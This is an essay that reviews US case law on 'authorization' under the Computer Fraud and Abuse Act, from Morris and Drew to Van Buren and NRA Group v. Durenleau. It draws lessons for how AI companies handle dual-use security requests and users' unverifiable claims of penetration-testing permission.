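# What courts mean by authorized access to a computer, and what AI refusal policies can borrow

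## What hacking law asks and what an AI model has to decide

Hacking laws punish people who use a computer without authorization, which means permission to use a computer, or part of one, from someone entitled to give it. The main federal law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and all fifty states have their own laws. Most of these laws depend on authorization but don't define it, so judges have worked out its meaning case by case. Companies that build AI models now face a similar problem when people ask their models for help breaking into computers. Some of these people are security professionals whom the computer's owner hired to break in, and others are criminals, but both may ask for the same thing in the same words.

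### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

By many accounts, the history of the act begins with *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager gets into the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal and mistakes it for a game. According to *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), President Reagan reportedly saw the film at Camp David and asked advisers whether such a thing could happen. Congress passed a narrow law in 1984 covering national security information, financial information and government computers. It widened the law substantially in 1986 and has amended it many times since. Today the act protects, in effect, any computer connected to the internet, though the word "hacking" does not appear in it.

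Section 1030(a)(2), the provision prosecutors charge most often, punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally using a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The elements other than authorization are easy to prove. Courts count reading data on a screen as obtaining it, and the government need not show that the defendant meant to steal or defraud. A case therefore depends almost entirely on whether the defendant had authorization.

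Congress defined exceeding authorized access but not access "without authorization". Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, to exceed authorized access is "to access a computer with authorization" and then use that access to obtain or alter information that one is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The missing definition affects both phrases, because a person must have authorization before they can exceed it.

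Congress seems to have meant to distinguish outsiders from insiders. A hacker with no rights on a machine acts without authorization, while an employee who opens files that are closed to her exceeds the authorization she has. An early case showed how little this distinction settled. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and it shut down a good portion of the early internet. He was charged under a provision that covered only access without authorization, and he argued that he was an insider because he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. A federal appeals court disagreed because he had used flaws in an email program and in a program for looking up other users, which in its view had nothing to do with the "intended function" of either. The statute did not supply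 this test, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr (2003), in *Cybercrime's Scope*, traces it to the social norms of computer users, under which whoever runs a program on a network implicitly permits others to use it in the ordinary way but not to exploit its weaknesses.

### Three tests for authorization

Most later disputes involve one of three tests. Under a contract-based test, access is unauthorized if it breaks written terms, such as a website's terms of service or a workplace policy. Under a code-based test, access is unauthorized if it gets past a technical barrier, such as a password check. Under a purpose-based test, access is unauthorized if the person uses it for a purpose the owner did not allow.

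Kerr gives an example in which the tests produce different results. A student researching the Ku Klux Klan goes online through AOL, whose terms forbid members to transmit hateful content. She opens a Klan website that admits only white supremacists and clicks "I agree," although she is not one. A link leads her to a university's site on the history of the Klan, where she guesses a username and password. Finally, she emails some of what she found to a friend who has told her to stop sending such things. A contract-based test could count both the AOL session and the visit to the Klan site against her. A code-based test covers only the guessed password. The email fits neither test well, because the friend had no contract with her and set up no barrier.

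In *Shurgard v. Safeguard*, a dispute between two self-storage companies, the court judged authorization by an employee's purpose. The employee had access to his employer's confidential business plan and emailed trade secrets to a competitor before he left to join it. The court refused to dismiss the employer's suit, reasoning that his authorization had ended when he began acting on the competitor's behalf. Ohm objects in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* that such a test makes liability depend on what a person was thinking while clicking the mouse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the purpose-based test in 2021 but left open whether authorization depends on technical barriers or written terms.

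Kerr argues that courts first read the law so broadly because many of the early cases were civil suits. The CFAA lets victims sue over the same conduct that it makes a crime, for instance where their losses reach $5,000 within a year. A judge deciding whether one business should pay another for sharp practice will stretch an ambiguous phrase more readily than a judge who may have to send someone to prison. But the phrase is the same in both kinds of case, so prosecutors can then use a broad reading from a business dispute. This is a reason for caution in borrowing any of these tests for AI. The consequences of getting a particular kind of case wrong helped shape them, and a wrong refusal by a model has different consequences.

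### Penetration tests and dual-use requests

In a penetration test, a system owner has specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. The system owner is the person or body that controls the system and can permit others to use or test it. A scope document, the written agreement between the two sides, states which systems the testers may attack, how and when they may do it, and whom to call.

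Within those limits, testers do much of what intruders do, because their job is to imitate an attack. The AI company Anthropic, in an account of the security safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, lists some of the steps: gaining access by unexpected means, escalating privileges (turning a limited account into a more powerful one), moving laterally (from one machine to others on the same network) and developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

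This makes a request for help with it a dual-use request, one whose answer would help a defender and an attacker alike. Nearly all security knowledge is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone does not tell a company what to refuse. Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups:

- It prohibits work such as building ransomware or sabotaging power and water systems, because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. The line is not clean. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques on this list, including ways of evading detection software.
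- It rates penetration testing, exploit development and the hunt for flaws that other widely available models would miss as high-risk dual use.
- It rates scanning publicly accessible systems, and finding flaws that other tools can already find, as low-risk dual use.
- It treats secure coding, patching, log analysis and the like as benign.

A hired tester's request usually falls in the high-risk group. Anthropic writes that context distinguishes legitimate requests in this group from harmful ones: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The CFAA leaves nearly the same question to the courts.

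### How a refusal policy works

A refusal policy is the set of rules, training and filters that determine which requests an AI system declines. These parts work separately, so one can block a request that another lets through.

One part is the model's own trained behavior. The developer writes down how it wants the model to respond and trains the model toward that description. OpenAI publishes its description as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. It also acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully match the document. Training can lag behind a change in the text, it can never cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in new situations. OpenAI's *An updated Model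 Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganized the guidance in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Those two values are in tension when a model receives a dual-use request and cannot tell whose intent it is serving.

Filters, usually called classifiers, are another part. These separate AI systems check the traffic to and from the main model and can block a request that the main model would have answered. Anthropic makes its classifiers out of versions of Claude with special prompts or extra training. It sets their cut-off cautiously, with what it calls a safety margin, knowingly blocking some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. For the high-risk group, it set out to block such requests generally until it had better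 means of limiting access to "known good actors", which means that a tester with a genuine contract is refused as well as a thief.

The usage rules bind the user. A company enforces them with automated systems and human reviewers, and some of this monitoring happens after the model has answered, when the company may have more evidence than a single message. Some companies also run access programs, such as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, that check who users are and then relax security refusals for them. Approved users must still follow the usage rules.

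### The court's position and the model's

A court judges a person for a past act, and whether the person did it is often the hardest part of the case. In *State v. Allen*, a 1996 Kansas case that Kerr discusses, the defendant had repeatedly dialed into a telephone company's computer that could be manipulated to give free long-distance calls. Investigators suspected that he had guessed a password and then deleted the logs, but they could establish only that he had reached the password prompt. The Kansas Supreme Court held that this was not access.

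A model, by contrast, gets a request for help with an entry that has not happened and may never happen. In a chat it gives advice, and someone else decides what to do with it. The difference is smaller when the model works as an agent and runs commands itself, but it still has to decide before each step whether to take it.

Courts also have more evidence than a model does. They have logs, contracts and witnesses, and lawyers on both sides to test them. In *Fugarino v. State*, a Georgia case, a programmer deleted his employer's code in a rage after the company hired someone else. The court heard testimony that he had told a colleague the code was his and nobody else would work on it, and testimony about how he deleted it. The judges concluded from the vindictive way he did this that he knew he had no authority. A model has little such evidence. OpenAI says the assistant can rely only on what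 it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. An authorization claim, meaning a user's statement that they have permission, reaches the model as text, as does any scope document the user pastes in. A court can summon the person who signed the document, but a model in an ordinary chat cannot contact the company to check it.

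A criminal defendant gets the benefit of the doubt, because the government must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Allen went free even though the suspicion against him may well have been correct. A filter with a wide safety margin does the opposite and blocks any request that doesn't look clearly safe. That standard would be intolerable in a criminal court, but it is easier to defend in a refusal policy, because someone wrongly refused loses much less than someone wrongly convicted.

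A wrong refusal does less harm to one person than a wrong conviction. A first conviction under section 1030(a)(2) can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for private gain, acted to further another crime, or took information worth more than $5,000. A security tester whom a model wrongly refuses loses some hours, and she can reword the request, use another tool, or apply to an access program. But she may have nobody to appeal to, whereas a convicted defendant can appeal and sometimes win. A Washington court, for example, reversed the conviction of a police officer who had looked up female students' license photographs, because the workplace rules had not made his access conditional on how he used the data. Many other testers may also get the same refusal on the same day, so the small losses add up for the people who fix security holes.

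If the model instead errs by helping an intruder, the harm falls on the system owner, who is outside the conversation, and the developer cannot take the answer back. The owner can sue the intruder under the CFAA within two years if someone identifies the intruder.

### Three people, one sentence

Suppose three people each tell an AI model, "I have permission to test this company's customer portal; help me find a way in." The first is a tester the company has hired, who has a signed scope document that names the portal. The second is a former employee who used to test the portal and thinks his old permission still holds. The third is an intruder who has copied the wording testers use for such requests.

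If all three got in and the matter reached a court, the court would have three different cases to decide. The tester would produce her scope document. The former employee's case would be the hardest. Since 2021 at least one federal district court has held that losing a job can end a person's authorization, as Berris notes. But the statute covers only intentional access, which the Senate report on the 1986 amendments contrasted with access that is "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless". His lawyer could therefore argue that his access was not intentional in that sense, and the court could look at what the company told him when he left. The intruder would have no document and no history with the company, and logs might show what he took.

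The tester, the intruder and the former employee all send the model the same sentence. The claim in it is true when the tester makes it, a lie when the intruder makes it, and an honest mistake when the former employee makes it. Even perfect lie detection would stop only the intruder, because the former employee believes what he is typing. Without more information, the model's decision is in effect a rule for everybody who sends those words. Whether it is a good rule depends on how many of the senders are testers, how much the answer adds to what an intruder could already do, and how much damage a break-in would cause. The model can reply with a question, such as which systems are in scope or who signed the agreement. The tester can answer from her document, but an intruder who has read a few such documents can make up an answer that looks just as good.

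## Permission defined by written terms: United States v. Drew

In 2008 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles tried a Missouri woman, Lori Drew, for computer crime because an account she had helped to run on a social networking site broke the site's rules. The charge depended entirely on the contract-based test, since nobody had guessed a password or exploited a flaw.

### The false profile

*United States v. Drew* (2009), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, summarizes the indictment, not all of which the prosecutors proved. In September 2006, Drew and others registered a profile on MySpace, a forerunner of Facebook, for a fictitious 16-year-old boy named "Josh Evans", and posted a photograph of a real boy without his knowledge. They used the profile to contact Megan Meier, a 13-year-old former classmate of Drew's daughter. "Josh" flirted with Megan at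 first, then turned on her one day in October. Megan killed herself later that day, and Drew then had the account deleted.

Missouri prosecutors brought no charges. A spokesman for the local sheriff said that Drew's behavior might have been rude and immature but was not illegal. Prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace kept its servers, based their case on the site's terms of service. Members promised to give truthful registration details and not to post false information or other people's photographs without consent. The prosecutors argued that MySpace had authorized only people who followed the terms, so every use of the Josh Evans account was unauthorized access under the CFAA.

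Prosecutors charged Drew with conspiracy and with three felonies, each of which required that the access had furthered a civil wrong, the intentional infliction of emotional distress. The jury deadlocked on the conspiracy charge and acquitted her of the felonies. It convicted her of three misdemeanors, which required only unauthorized access that obtained information. Those convictions therefore rested solely on the breach of MySpace's terms.

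The prosecutors still asked for three years in prison, the maximum. In their sentencing memorandum, they argued that Drew had callously caused Megan's death, and they never mentioned the terms of service, according to *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, which Kerr filed with the Supreme Court in 2020. Kerr concludes that a power to prosecute people for breaking written limits is "a power to prosecute anyone the government thinks needs prosecuting." He is not neutral, because he had worked on Drew's defense without pay, but the memorandum fits his reading.

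### Why the judge set the verdict aside

Judge George Wu threw out the convictions in August 2009, but he accepted that written terms can define authorization. To authorize ordinarily means to give permission, and he thought it reasonable to say that a website's owner may set conditions for public access and announce them in writing. A deliberate breach of MySpace's terms could therefore count as unauthorized access.

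If breaching a website's terms makes access unauthorized, then every conscious breach is a federal misdemeanor, because anyone who contacts a site and reads its response already satisfies the other elements of the crime. Wu held that the statute, read that way, was void for vagueness. This constitutional doctrine requires a criminal law to let ordinary people understand what it forbids and to give police and prosecutors at least minimal guidelines for enforcing it.

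Wu began his analysis of notice with the statute, which does not suggest that it makes breaches of contract crimes. People who break a contract expect to be sued at worst. MySpace members also could not tell which breaches would end their authorization, because the terms banned chain letters, gambling, covering up the advertising banner on one's own profile and much else without specifying which violations would do so. The terms allowed use of the site "if you agree to abide by" the law and the agreement, which Wu found cryptic. A member who agrees and later breaks a rule has still met that condition.

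Many members would not have known the terms. In 2006 a person could join MySpace by ticking a box without opening the terms, which were behind a link at the bottom of the page. MySpace could change them by posting a notice on the site, so a member would have had to check at every login to be sure of the current terms.

Wu also worried that if terms of service mark the boundary, the website's owner becomes "the party who ultimately defines the criminal conduct", and owners do not draft terms the way legislatures are supposed to draft laws. MySpace banned "unfair" content without defining the word and kept sole discretion to decide what content was prohibited. Its terms also sent disputes to arbitration if either side asked, and Wu wondered whether a private arbitrator would have to rule on the breach before a criminal court could find a crime.

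Wu gave most weight to the lack of guidelines for enforcement. The prosecutors' reading would cover a lonely person who lied about their height, a student who posted pictures of classmates without asking, and a parent who messaged the neighbors to sell Girl Scout cookies. It would also have covered Megan Meier, who was younger than MySpace's minimum age of 14. The statute did not require the website to complain, and MySpace had not complained about Drew. The government answered that the law reaches only intentional access. Wu wrote that this requirement hardly limits anything if a conscious breach of terms is enough to meet it. The prosecutors filed an appeal and then withdrew it, so no higher court reviewed his decision.

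### A confidentiality agreement and 150,000 prices

Nearly all the decisions that supported the prosecutors' theory came from civil suits. An important one was *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Explorica, Inc.* (2001), which Judge Coffin wrote for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers most of New England. EF sold tours to high school students. Philip Gormley, one of its vice presidents, left for a new competitor, Explorica, which planned to undercut EF's prices. EF published more than 150,000 prices on its website, so Explorica hired a consulting firm, Zefer, to build a scraper, a program that collects information from one web page after another. The scraper sent EF's site over 30,000 queries, and Explorica set its own prices a little lower.

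Anyone could visit the site and, with enough patience, copy the prices by hand. The court nevertheless relied on a confidentiality agreement from Gormley's employment at EF to find that Explorica had probably exceeded its authorized access. The agreement barred him from sharing any information whose use "might reasonably be construed to be contrary to the interests of EF." He had given Zefer EF's tour and city codes and advice on how the site worked.

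EF won a preliminary injunction against a competitor, and nobody faced prison. But the provision the court interpreted also defines a crime, which is how, as Kerr warned, a broad reading adopted in a business dispute comes to be applied in prosecutions.

### How the test lost ground

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this reading in *United States v. Nosal* (Kozinski, 2012). David Nosal had left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to help him start a rival. They logged in with their own credentials, downloaded names and contact details from a confidential database, and passed them to him. They were allowed to use the database, but company policy forbade them to disclose its contents. Kozinski, writing for nine of the eleven judges on an en banc (larger than usual) panel, held that an employee does not exceed authorized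 access by breaking a rule about how to use information.

Nosal was charged under a section that requires intent to defraud, so the government could argue that its reading did not threaten harmless rule-breakers. Kozinski answered that "exceeds authorized access" has one definition for the whole act, so it must mean the same thing under section 1030(a)(2), which requires no fraud. He gave examples of people the government's reading would make criminals. Employees could read a newspaper's sports section at their desks, but visiting ESPN's website would be a crime. Someone short and homely who called himself "tall, dark and handsome" on a dating site would be committing a federal crime. So would teenagers who had used Google before March 2012, because until then its terms excluded minors. Kozinski described such private policies as "lengthy, opaque, subject to change and seldom read." The government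 promised not to prosecute minor violations, but he cited Drew as a reason not to rely on that promise.

The holding is narrower than these examples suggest. Kozinski excluded only limits on how information is used, so an employee who may see product information but opens customer records still exceeds authorized access. He also said the statute targets getting around technological barriers, which left it unclear how much a purely written limit on access counts. Other appeals courts continued to enforce workplace policies through the CFAA until the Supreme Court ruled on the question in 2021.

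The next challenge came from Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University who planned to break hiring websites' terms of service to test whether the sites rank candidates differently by race or gender. They would create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs, and compare the rankings. Every fake profile would state that it was fake, but sites such as LinkedIn and Monster forbid false information anyway. The researchers sued before starting, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their freedom of speech. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that he did not expect such a prosecution but would not call one impossible.

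In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia avoided the constitutional question by holding that the research would not be a crime. He reasoned, much as Wu had, that terms of service give too little warning and that enforcing them through criminal law would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature." But Wu had accepted that terms could define authorization and then found the result unconstitutional, whereas Bates interpreted the statute so that breaking a public website's terms is not a crime. He held that access is without authorization only when a user bypasses an "authentication gate", such as a password prompt, that checks whether the user is the person with access rights. He took the idea from Kerr, who had proposed in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2015) that access is unauthorized when the owner requires authentication and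 the person who gets in is neither the authenticated user nor that user's agent.

The researchers' fake accounts passed this test because the sites gave a username and password to anyone who signed up, and the researchers would log in with the ones they got. Bates did not decide whether the result would be different for someone who got in with false or borrowed business license details, as Wilson had apparently once done with borrowed business information on another site. He also left open the possibility of civil liability, and LinkedIn later won on a contract claim against the data company hiQ. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if the terms do not set the limits of what a user may do behind the login screen, it is unclear what does.

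### The case for written limits

That gap is the best argument for the contract-based test. A password prompt can check who someone is, but not what they will do with the information. A company that wants its staff to use a client database for work, and not for a future competitor, has to put that limit in words. Judge Silverman, dissenting in *Nosal*, compared this to a bank teller, who may handle the bank's money but not take it home, and to a car buyer, who may drive around the block but not to Mexico on a drug run. People understand such limits without a physical barrier. Kerr grants that the problem is real, since an insider can easily copy sensitive records and few federal crimes fit if the records are not trade secrets, but he thinks Congress should solve it.

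Written limits can also give better notice than the alternatives. In 2003 the First Circuit, which had decided *Explorica*, heard a separate appeal by Zefer, the firm that built the scraper. The trial judge had asked whether the scraping went beyond the "reasonable expectations" of EF and its ordinary users. In *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Zefer Corporation*, the First Circuit rejected that standard as too imprecise, since an owner can easily spell out what it forbids: "If EF wants to ban scrapers, let it say so". One plain sentence on a home page is fairer to visitors than a judge's later guess at what the owner would have wanted. The notice objection is therefore strongest against long terms that nobody reads, and weaker against a warning like the one employees saw on the opening screen of Korn/Ferry's database, which said that it was for company business only.

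If courts enforced only the clear and important limits, Kerr argues, they would have to make up the list themselves, case by case, and nobody could know in advance what was on it. Enforcing every limit would be absurd, as he showed by announcing terms for a legal blog that barred anyone who had visited Alaska or had the middle name Ralph. His argument is a convincing reason not to send people to prison for breaking terms, but it has much less force when the consequence is a lawsuit, a closed account or a refused request.

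### A contract that grants permission

In all of these cases the person already had some access, and the written terms took part of it away. A penetration tester, by contrast, starts with no right to break in, and the scope document gives her one. If she guesses a password, she bypasses an authentication gate just as an intruder would, but her act is lawful because the system owner agreed to it. So even a court that applied only the code-based test would want to see the document. With the decline of the contract-based test, breaking terms of service is no longer a crime in itself, but written terms are still the ordinary proof that a penetration test is lawful.

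The objections in *Drew* also apply only weakly to a scope document. The owner and the testers agree on it for a particular job, so the testers know what it contains, unlike the millions of people who ticked MySpace's box. And because it names the systems that testers may attack, it mostly sets limits on access, which still count after *Nosal*.

An AI model should not refuse a request only because it would breach a website's terms. A model that refused all such requests would have refused to help Wilson and Mislove with research that a federal court found lawful, and it would have enforced whatever each website's lawyers had chosen to write. Those are serious faults even though the rule would be easy to apply, since the terms are public and a model can often read them. A breach can still be one sign among others that a request is harmful, for example when someone wants fake profiles to harass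 a person.

A scope document is much better evidence of permission, but a pasted copy can mislead a model in several ways.

- The copy may not be genuine. Anyone can type a company's name and a signature into a template.
- It may not be current. The work may have ended, or the owner may have changed the terms since.
- It may not be complete. Even Gormley's sweeping confidentiality agreement made an exception for information generally known in the industry. A user who pastes one page of a scope document can likewise leave out the page that excludes the system they are asking about.

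The court in *Explorica* had the agreement itself and the emails in which Gormley explained how to find the prices. Zefer's position was closer to a model's, because it built a tool to a client's instructions, had signed no agreement with EF, and may not have known that Gormley had. The First Circuit would not treat Zefer as bound by the agreement on that record, though it left EF free to prove later that Zefer knew of it. The court also barred Zefer from helping Explorica use the scraper again. But Zefer knew who its client was and could have asked Gormley what he had signed, while a model that asks the same question has only the user's word for the answer.

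### Terms for the AI company's own service

The objections to the contract-based test don't prevent an AI company from setting terms for its own users. It can require them to test only systems they have permission to test, and it can close the accounts of those who lie. Wu and Bates objected to prison for breach of contract, but both accepted that a breach may have civil consequences. A company that refuses a request or closes an account under its own rules doesn't make breaking those rules a crime. The objection about notice still matters for the company, because testers can't plan their work around rules that are vague or change without warning.

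But such terms do not give a company evidence that its users are complying. MySpace required truthful registration details, and at one point it was gaining about 230,000 accounts a day. One of its vice presidents testified at Drew's trial that there was no way to know how many of its 400 million profiles broke the terms. An AI company that makes users promise they have permission has the same problem. The promise gives the company grounds to act once it discovers a lie, but that may be well after the model has answered.

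Suppose the model asks each of the three people who want a way into the customer portal for their scope document. The tester pastes a genuine one that names the portal. The former employee pastes a genuine one from his old job, and the intruder pastes a template with the company's name filled in. The model cannot tell the tester's document from the intruder's. But if the former employee's document has an end date or names his old team, the model may be able to help him by pointing this out and telling him to check with the company before he does anything. A pasted document is more reliable when it counts against the person who supplied it, because people don't forge documents to show that they lack permission. If the tester's document excluded the portal's payment system, the model could decline to help with that part without deciding whether the rest was genuine.

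## Permission and purpose: Van Buren v. United States

Employers' computer rules often limit why staff may use a system, as well as which parts of it they may open. *Van Buren v. United States*, decided in June 2021, was the Supreme Court's first serious examination of the CFAA. The justices voted six to three to reject the purpose-based test, under which a person would commit a federal crime by using a system for a forbidden reason.

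### A license plate for $5,000

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man named Andrew Albo for a loan even though, according to Ohm, he had been warned to stay away from Albo. Albo recorded the request and took it to the sheriff's office, and the FBI set up a sting. Albo then offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a license plate. He said that it belonged to a woman he had met at a strip club and that he wanted to know whether she was an undercover officer. Van Buren used his own valid login to search a law enforcement database for the plate, which was fictitious.

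Van Buren's department allowed officers to use the database only for police work, and he knew this from his training. Prosecutors charged him with exceeding authorized access, a jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Nobody claimed that he had bypassed a technical barrier. He could look up any plate when he had a police reason to, and prosecutors argued that he exceeded his access by looking one up without such a reason.

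### Fifteen years of disagreement

Federal appeals courts had long disagreed about such cases. Jacob Citrin looked for properties that his employer, International Airport Centers, might buy, and recorded his findings on a company laptop. According to Quimbee's *International Airport Centers v. Citrin*, he decided to break his employment contract and go into business for himself, and before returning the laptop he loaded a program that securely erased files, including evidence of his misconduct. The company sued.

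In 2006 Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, held that Citrin had acted without authorization because, as in *Shurgard*, his authority ended when he turned against his employer's interests. Posner based this on agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. The company had not withdrawn Citrin's permission and did not yet know it had a reason to.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, applied a purpose-based test in a criminal case in 2010. Roberto Rodriguez, a Social Security Administration employee, used the agency's databases to look up private details of people he knew, although the agency forbade employees to use them for personal reasons. PogoWasRight's *Conviction of former SSA employee for violating Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* quotes the court's description of the issue as whether "the prying by a former bureaucrat" is criminal. The court held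 that it was, even though Rodriguez had not sought financial gain. The same court later upheld Van Buren's conviction.

Other circuits refused to consider purpose. *Gates of Computer Trespass* (Zhao, 2023) describes a Fourth Circuit case about an employee much like Citrin. He downloaded his employer's confidential documents, resigned, and used them in a presentation for a competitor, but the court found no violation because he had been entitled to open them. The Second Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Valle* (2015). Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, had written in online chats about kidnapping and eating women, and he looked up a woman he knew in a police database. The court reversed his CFAA conviction because he had permission to search the database and the statute could reasonably be read either way. It applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve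 real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

### How the majority read the statute

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion begins with the definition of exceeding authorized access, which covers information that a person is "not entitled so to obtain". The parties disagreed about the word "so", which the government took to mean "in that particular manner or circumstance". On that reading, an officer who may obtain plate records for police work is not entitled "so" to obtain them for a bribe. Van Buren's lawyers argued that "so" must refer to a manner of obtaining information already mentioned in the definition, and that the only one mentioned is using a computer one is authorized to use.

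Barrett agreed with Van Buren that a person who may open Folder Y on a computer can do so for any reason without violating the CFAA, but exceeds her authorized access if she opens Folder X, which is closed to her. In the Court's example, the government's reading would let an employee lawfully take a file from Folder Y in the morning for a business meeting, but make it a crime to take the same file in the afternoon for a résumé to send to a competitor (IPWatchdog, 2021). Barrett's main objection was that the circumstance making the second act a crime appears nowhere in the statute and could come from a state law, a private contract or anywhere else.

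The government replied that "so" would then add nothing to the definition. Barrett answered with the example of a person who may read certain files on paper but not on the computer. Without "so", that person could obtain the electronic copies and argue in her defense that she was entitled to the information anyway.

Barrett then drew the gates-up-or-down test from the structure of the law. Under this test, a person either can or cannot enter a computer, and either can or cannot enter a given area inside it. The test is the same for outsiders and insiders, whereas the government wanted purpose to count only for insiders. Mann, in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, points out that the government never explained why the law would forbid entering a file for a bad purpose but not entering the computer itself for one. Barrett also found support in the law's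 history. The 1984 version had expressly covered people who used permitted access for purposes outside their permission, and Congress removed the reference to purpose in 1986.

Barrett also worried, as Kozinski had in *Nosal*, that the government's reading would make criminals of too many people. Her examples, such as reading the news at work or using a false name on Facebook, were much like his. She treated them as extra support for a conclusion she had already drawn from the text.

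The government tried to limit the reach of its interpretation by saying that the statute covers rules about access, not rules about what people do with information afterward. Barrett thought this would make the law arbitrary. One police department might forbid officers to use the database for anything but police work, while another might forbid them to use information from the database for anything but police work. The two chiefs could easily have meant the same thing. But under the government's interpretation, Van Buren would have committed a crime in the first department, because its rule restricts access, and only broken a workplace rule in the second, because its rule restricts use.

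The argument from the word "so" is the weakest part of the opinion, since the word can easily take either meaning. The argument from arbitrariness is stronger because it doesn't depend on grammar, and because the government created the problem by conceding that misusing information is not in itself a crime.

### Justice Thomas's dissent

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, thought an ordinary reader would say that Van Buren had exceeded his authorized access because he used the database in circumstances that his department expressly forbade. Thomas emphasized the word "entitled". According to the Congressional Research Service, he argued that a person is entitled to do something only when "proper grounds" are in place. For example, an employee entitled to pull a fire alarm during a fire is not entitled to pull it to delay a meeting.

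Property law generally limits permission by purpose. A parking attendant may drive a customer's car to a space but may not take it for a joyride. Someone who has permission to enter land for one purpose but enters for another is a trespasser. *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Contracts 2d, Torts 2d, and Model Penal Code* (American Law Institute, 2021) records that Thomas drew on two Restatements, which are the institute's summaries of American case law, and on its Model Penal Code. These principles were in place when Congress wrote the CFAA, and the majority itself treated the statute as a kind of trespass law. Thomas saw no reason to disregard purpose when the permission is to use a computer.

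He admitted that his reading would make a great deal of common activity criminal, but he wrote that federal law already does that, for example by making it a crime to take a grain of sand from the National Mall. The Daily Signal's *High Court Gets It Right* quotes his reply to the majority's worry: "that discomfort does not give us authority to alter statutes." He also argued that the majority's own test had the same problem. If an employer categorically bans staff from the games folder on their computers, an employee who plays solitaire has entered a closed area and might be a criminal under that test.

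The dissent fits ordinary speech better than the majority opinion, and it is hard to rebut on Van Buren's own facts. No officer could think his login entitled him to sell the identity of a possible undercover colleague. Thomas's analogies are less convincing for the millions of people Barrett had in mind. A parking attendant knows without reading a policy that joyrides are forbidden, but an office worker who checks the news at lunch may not know whether a policy forbids it or whether anyone at the company cares.

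### The two footnotes

The Court rejected limits based on purpose, but it didn't say which kinds of limits make access unauthorized. In footnote 8, Barrett wrote that the Court need not decide whether the test for authorization depends only on technological limits "or instead also looks to limits contained in contracts or policies". In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, Kerr (2021) recalls that the footnote puzzled him at first, because the case was about a workplace policy and the Court had just held that the policy did not matter.

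Footnote 9 suggests that the gates are technical barriers. It compares the gates-up-or-down test with another section of the CFAA, which bans trafficking in passwords. That section depends on authentication, the idea that Bates, in *Sandvig*, had taken from Kerr. But Barrett used the comparison only to support her reading of the statute and did not adopt authentication as the test. Kerr argues in *Focusing the CFAA in Van Buren* that the opinion gives lower courts good grounds to adopt that test but doesn't require them to.

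The Congressional Research Service suggests several ways to reconcile footnote 8 with the rest of the opinion. Perhaps a written rule can close off a place, such as the games folder, but cannot limit a person's reasons for entering an open one. Perhaps the test is mainly technical, but written terms affect what a barrier means. For example, a password hardly keeps people out if the company shares it and its policy lets them use it. Or perhaps the Court wanted to leave room for earlier decisions in which a letter telling someone to stay away ended their authorization.

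If written rules can close off places, some of the arbitrariness Barrett objected to returns. An employer that cannot enforce "use this database only for work" through the CFAA could move the sensitive records into a folder and write "do not open this folder." Ohm thinks courts will rarely treat such a rule as a gate if it is buried in a document nobody reads, since people can see from a distance whether a real gate is open. Zhao is less confident, and asks whether a gate can close because of who someone is, for instance when an employee leaves but the old password still works.

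### Open gates and road signs: NRA Group v. Durenleau

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took up the question footnote 8 left open. Nicole Durenleau was a senior compliance manager at NRA Group, a debt collection firm. In January 2021, while she was at home with COVID and had no company laptop, her supervisor found a letter on her desk about an expired state license, which the firm had until the end of that day to renew. The chief executive told her by email that how she renewed it was her problem.

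Durenleau couldn't remember her password for the licensing system. She gave her work login to a friend in the marketing department, Jamie Badaczewski, who logged in as her and found the password in a spreadsheet called "My Passwords.xlsx". The firm renewed the license that afternoon. The next day Badaczewski logged in as Durenleau again and emailed her the whole spreadsheet. Badaczewski first sent it to Durenleau's private Gmail account, apparently by accident, because that address began the same way as Durenleau's work address.

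NRA's policies forbade employees to share passwords for any reason or to store them in readable form. By April, Durenleau had resigned, citing sexual harassment, and the firm had fired Badaczewski. NRA then sued them under the CFAA and other laws. The women won on the CFAA claims in both the district court and the Third Circuit. In the Third Circuit's opinion, which NRA later attached to its *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate*, Judge Thomas Ambro wrote that "the gates were up, even if the road signs" told the women to stop and turn around. The road signs were the company's policies. The court held that, without evidence of code-based hacking, an employer cannot use the CFAA against current employees for breaking its computer-use policies. Like Kozinski, Ambro was wary of widening the crime by ruling for an employer.

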